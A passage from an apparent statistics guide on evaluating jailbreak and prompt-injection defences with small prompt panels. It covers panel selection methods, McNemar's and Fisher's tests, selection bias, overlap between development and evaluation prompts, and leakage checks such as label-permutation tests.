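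Anchor Points groups questions on which earlier models behaved alike and keeps one from each group. It was the best method with ten questions, but it could not reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Other methods were much worse at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks, which chooses questions with IRT, needed a gap of 12.5 points, and random selection needed 20.

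With about 250 or more questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could rank models 2 points apart. Anchor Points did better only on small panels and was the worst method at 1,000 questions. At that size, 47% of its groups on MMLU-Pro contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all the questions. A single selected question had to represent each of these large, varied groups.

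Models of similar size are harder to separate. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of them scoring between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. No panel of 25 questions could reliably rank pairs less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. With 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably rank pairs 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that. Two defences on the same model are likely to be closer than most of these pairs.

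Ranking two systems correctly 80% of the time is also a much lower standard than an 80% chance of a significant result. For a random panel, the first requires a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors and the second requires 2.80, so the second needs a gap 3.3 times as large or a panel 11 times as large. If 250 random questions are just enough to rank models 2 points apart correctly 80% of the time, the gap would have to be nearly 7 points for McNemar's test to detect it with 80% power.

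A panel can estimate scores poorly and still compare systems well. If it makes both systems look 5 points better than they are, the errors cancel in the difference. For example, Yauney and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, 100 questions chosen by Anchor Points gave less accurate scores than 100 random ones but correctly ranked pairs of models that were closer in score. A team comparing defences should judge a selection method by how well it preserves the differences between systems.

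Two systems can also have the same overall safety but fail on different prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had matching ability on every benchmark but had different outcomes on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. More than half of these pairs were versions or sizes of a model from one company. Two such systems could get the same score on a panel chosen to measure a single level of safety, even if one fails mainly on disguised requests and the other on plain ones.

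### When the choice of prompts biases the test

Leaving prompts out does not in itself bias McNemar's test. A team can drop every prompt longer than 500 words, or every prompt in a language it can't judge, if it sets the rule in advance and the rule doesn't depend on how the compared defences performed. The result then applies to the kind of prompt that remains. If the team tries several rules and keeps the one that gives the clearest difference, the p-value is no longer valid.

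Keeping only the prompts on which the undefended model failed causes a problem if the team also uses those same undefended outputs as the baseline. Every attack in the baseline succeeded by construction, so no attack can succeed only with the defence, and one discordant count is zero before the defended run begins. Teams are often tempted to select prompts this way because a defence has nothing to fix on the others.

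A team might start with 200 attack prompts, of which 40 always succeed, 40 succeed half the time and 120 never succeed. About 60 succeed in a first run without a defence, and the team keeps only those. It then adds a defence that has no effect. The 40 reliable attacks all succeed again, but only about half of the other 20 do.

| Baseline used for the 60 kept prompts | Attack succeeds only without the defence | Attack succeeds only with it | Exact p-value |
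|---|---|---|---|
| The run that selected the prompts | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| A fresh undefended run | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With the first baseline, attack success seems to fall from 100% to 83%, and the difference is highly significant. The 20 unreliable attacks were selected for the panel partly by luck, and that luck didn't repeat. A fresh baseline run removes this bias because the same drop then affects both sides of the comparison.

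The fresh run doesn't restore the prompts the team left out. A defence may worsen the model's responses to some of these prompts, for instance by encouraging it to discuss a request it used to refuse briefly, and this panel would miss most of that harm. The rule causes less trouble when the team compares two defences, because the undefended run favours neither if both are run afresh on the kept prompts.

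Selecting prompts from the compared defences' own results is a form of overlap, even if nobody tuned a defence on those prompts. Suppose a team runs A, B and a few other defences on 400 prompts, uses IRT to find the 50 most discriminating ones, and compares A with B on those 50 using the same outputs. A prompt discriminates well if the higher-rated defences hold on it and the lower-rated ones fail. If B is rated slightly higher by luck, the team will tend to select prompts where B held and A failed, which add to b.

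The team can avoid this by choosing prompts using only results from other systems. Fonseca Rivera et al. and Spagliardi et al. both did so when they tested their panels on held-out models. Yauney et al. also held out half of the questions to see whether a panel fitted the questions it came from better than new ones. They found almost no such effect when they selected from a whole benchmark and a modest one when they selected separately within each subject. Kübler et al. selected questions using the original model, which was one side of their comparison, but used a separate run of it as the baseline.

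### How two small panels come to share prompts

Two panels from one benchmark will usually overlap unless somebody prevents it. Take a benchmark of 400 prompts. One engineer draws 100 at random for development, and months later another draws 50 at random for evaluation without looking at the first list. Each evaluation prompt has a 100 in 400 chance of being a development prompt, so the two panels share 12.5 prompts on average. The number will usually be between 7 and 18. The probability of no shared prompts is

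C(300, 50) / C(400, 50)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. This is less than 1 in 5 million.

A quarter of the prompts in the evaluation panel were therefore also used in development. If a defence scores 28 points higher on development prompts than on new ones, then by the inflation formula its score on this panel would be 7 points too high.

Related prompts make the problem worse. If the 400 prompts consist of 80 requests, each under five jailbreaks, there is about a 24% chance that all five versions of an evaluation prompt's request stayed out of the development panel. On average, 38 of the 50 evaluation prompts would share a request with a development prompt, although only 12 or 13 would be exact repeats.

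If two engineers shuffle the list with the same random seed, and one takes the first 100 prompts for development while the other takes the first 50 for evaluation, every evaluation prompt will also be in the development panel. The same happens if both rank the prompts by information and take the top 100 and the top 50. Dividing the benchmark once, by underlying request, and selecting each panel only from its own part prevents this.

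Overlap between two panels is harmless when one is openly a smaller version of the other and neither influenced a defence. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* introduces SafeWebWorld, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which of a web agent's actions to carry out, which to ask the user about and which to block. It has 30,000 training examples, 1,000 for development and 3,000 for the final test. Before splitting the data, the paper grouped examples from the same scenario so that variants could not end up in different splits. It also checked the splits for copies and examples with similar meanings.

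The paper ran its open models on all 3,000 test examples and compared some of them with three commercial models on a fixed set of 300. It states that the 300 come from the test set, all of which it kept out of the training and tuning of its own method. Using the 300 is a legitimate way to compare systems with a tenth of the examples, but they can't independently confirm the result on the 3,000, because any luck in those 300 examples affects both results. Presenting them as a new panel would have led readers to count the same evidence twice.

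In SafeWebWorld, the five systems with results on both the full and reduced test sets rank in the same order by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the three kinds of case). But in cases where the correct choice was to ask the user, Llama 3.1 8B did so 74.3% of the time on the full set and 87.8% on the reduced one. The published percentages imply that the full set has 409 such cases and the reduced set only 41. A 95% Wilson interval for 36 correct out of 41 runs from about 74% to 95%, so the panel of 300 gives only a rough estimate for this kind of case.

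### Checking a reduced panel for overlap

The check has five steps:

1. Before drawing any panel, give every prompt a permanent identifier and record its groups, such as its underlying request, jailbreak template and source dataset.
2. Count the prompts and groups that appear in both the development and the held-out panel.
3. Tabulate b and c separately for shared and new prompts.
4. Repeat McNemar's test on the new prompts alone.
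5. Compare the two discordant splits with Fisher's exact test.

A prompt should keep its identifier when somebody rewords it, translates it or puts it inside a jailbreak. Text matching can find copies that have lost their identifiers. A team should define the groups before seeing the results, because afterwards it can pick whichever grouping makes the overlap look harmless. If the team's claim is about new jailbreak templates, a prompt counts as new only if its template is new too.

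The calculation below illustrates the last step using the 120-prompt example from the discussion of overlap, in which B's developers had tuned it on 40 of the prompts. The example's counts are invented.

| Discordant prompts | Attack succeeds only under A | Attack succeeds only under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| New | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| **Total** | 19 | 7 | 26 |

Fisher's exact test treats the totals in this table as fixed. Seven of the 26 discordant prompts went against B. If earlier use of a prompt made no difference, those seven would be a random selection from the 26, with C(26, 7) = 657,800 possible selections. In 3,432 of these, all seven are new prompts, as in the example, so the probability of that result is 0.0052. The only result at least as unlikely in the other direction is that all seven are shared prompts, which has a probability of 0.0012. Adding the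 two gives a p-value of about 0.006.

B's advantage therefore clearly differed between the shared and new prompts. The team should report the result on the new prompts as its main finding in any case. It should not pool all the prompts just because Fisher's test gives a p-value above 0.05, since on a small panel the test will often miss a real effect of overlap.

Fisher's test compares how the discordant prompts split, but ignores how many there are. If the shared prompts split 12 to 4 in B's favour and the new ones 3 to 1, both ratios are three to one and the p-value is 1. But B's advantage is 20 points on the 40 shared prompts and only 2.5 points on the 80 new ones. To compare these advantages, the team can shuffle the labels "shared" and "new" among all 120 prompts many times and count how often the advantages differ by at least the observed 17.5 points. This gives a p-value of roughly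 0.03. Like McNemar's test, both methods assume that prompts are independent.

### Few discordant pairs, and other explanations

A check that finds no sign of inflation is weak evidence if it uses only a few discordant pairs. The 120-prompt example had 12 shared and 14 new discordant prompts. If overlap makes every shared one favour B, while each new one is equally likely to favour either defence, Fisher's test will detect the difference about 91% of the time. With half as many prompts, giving 6 shared and 7 new discordant ones, it will detect the same effect only about 23% of the time.

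A panel of 50 is worse still. With a quarter of the prompts shared and 13% discordant, the team can expect about two shared and five new discordant prompts. Even if both shared prompts favour B and the new ones split 3 to 2 in B's favour, the p-value is 0.45. It falls below 0.05 only if all seven favour the same defence. Testing the five new prompts alone can't give a significant result either, because an exact test needs at least six discordant pairs.

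On a small panel, the number of shared prompts is more useful than any p-value. If 2 of 50 prompts are shared, they can't have moved the difference between the defences by more than a few percentage points. If 30 are shared, the team needs new prompts, whatever the result of Fisher's test.

Even a significant difference between shared and new prompts may have a cause other than earlier use. The shared prompts may be easier. If the panel was built with IRT, they may also come from the most discriminating part of the benchmark, where any two defences differ more often. The new prompts may be more recent and use techniques that neither defence can stop.

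Overlap is easier to interpret when both panels were drawn at random. The shared prompts are then a random sample of the evaluation panel, so they differ from the new prompts only by chance and in having been used before. If the overlap arose any other way, the team can compare the shared and new prompts on difficulty, age and type of attack.

### Permutation tests and retraining

Another kind of check examines a trained detector's performance instead of its prompts. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that checks for leakage in medical prediction models, where one patient may supply many rows of data. The software keeps related rows together, searches for near-duplicates and runs a *label-permutation test*, which shuffles the correct answers many times and compares the model's real score with its scores on the shuffled answers. The same procedure could be used on a prompt-injection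 detector, with "attack" and "harmless" as the answers.

Korkmaz simulated data with no real pattern to learn and then added leaks. For the three kinds of leak that revealed the outcome, the test detected the leak in 92% to 100% of cases. Without a leak, it raised a false alarm in 6% to 10.5% of cases, depending on the setting, above the intended 5%. This version of the test shuffled the answers but kept the model's predictions fixed. According to Korkmaz, retraining the model after each shuffle brings the false alarm rate down to 5% but takes much more computing.

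A model with real skill also does better on the real answers than on shuffled ones, so the test identifies leakage only when there should be nothing to learn. Any useful detector will pass it, as will one that has memorised the panel. For a team checking a defence, the test adds evidence that the verdicts aren't random, which is rarely in doubt, but it can't replace a count of shared prompts.

The software's second comparison is more useful for this purpose. It trains one version of a model with a suspected leak and one without, tests both on the same splits, and applies a paired permutation test to the differences. Korkmaz requires at least 5 repeats of the splitting for a p-value and recommends 20. In a case study with 20 repeats on gene-activity data, the AUC was 0.791 with the leaks and 0.611 without them, a difference of 0.180 (95% interval 0.172 to 0.186). The interval is narrow partly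 because every repeat used the same patients. It describes how much the result varies between splits of these data, and a new group could give a quite different figure.

A team with a trainable filter can do something similar with McNemar's test. It trains the filter once with the shared prompts and once without them, then runs both versions on those prompts. Each prompt is its own control, so differences in difficulty or age can't explain the result. If the full version stops 12 attacks that the other version misses, and the reverse never happens, the exact p-value is 0.0005 and the advantage comes from training on those prompts. The team should replace the removed prompts with others of the same general kind, since a filter with less training data may do worse for that reason alone. The method doesn't work for a system prompt that people revised by hand, because they can't forget the attacks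 they have read.
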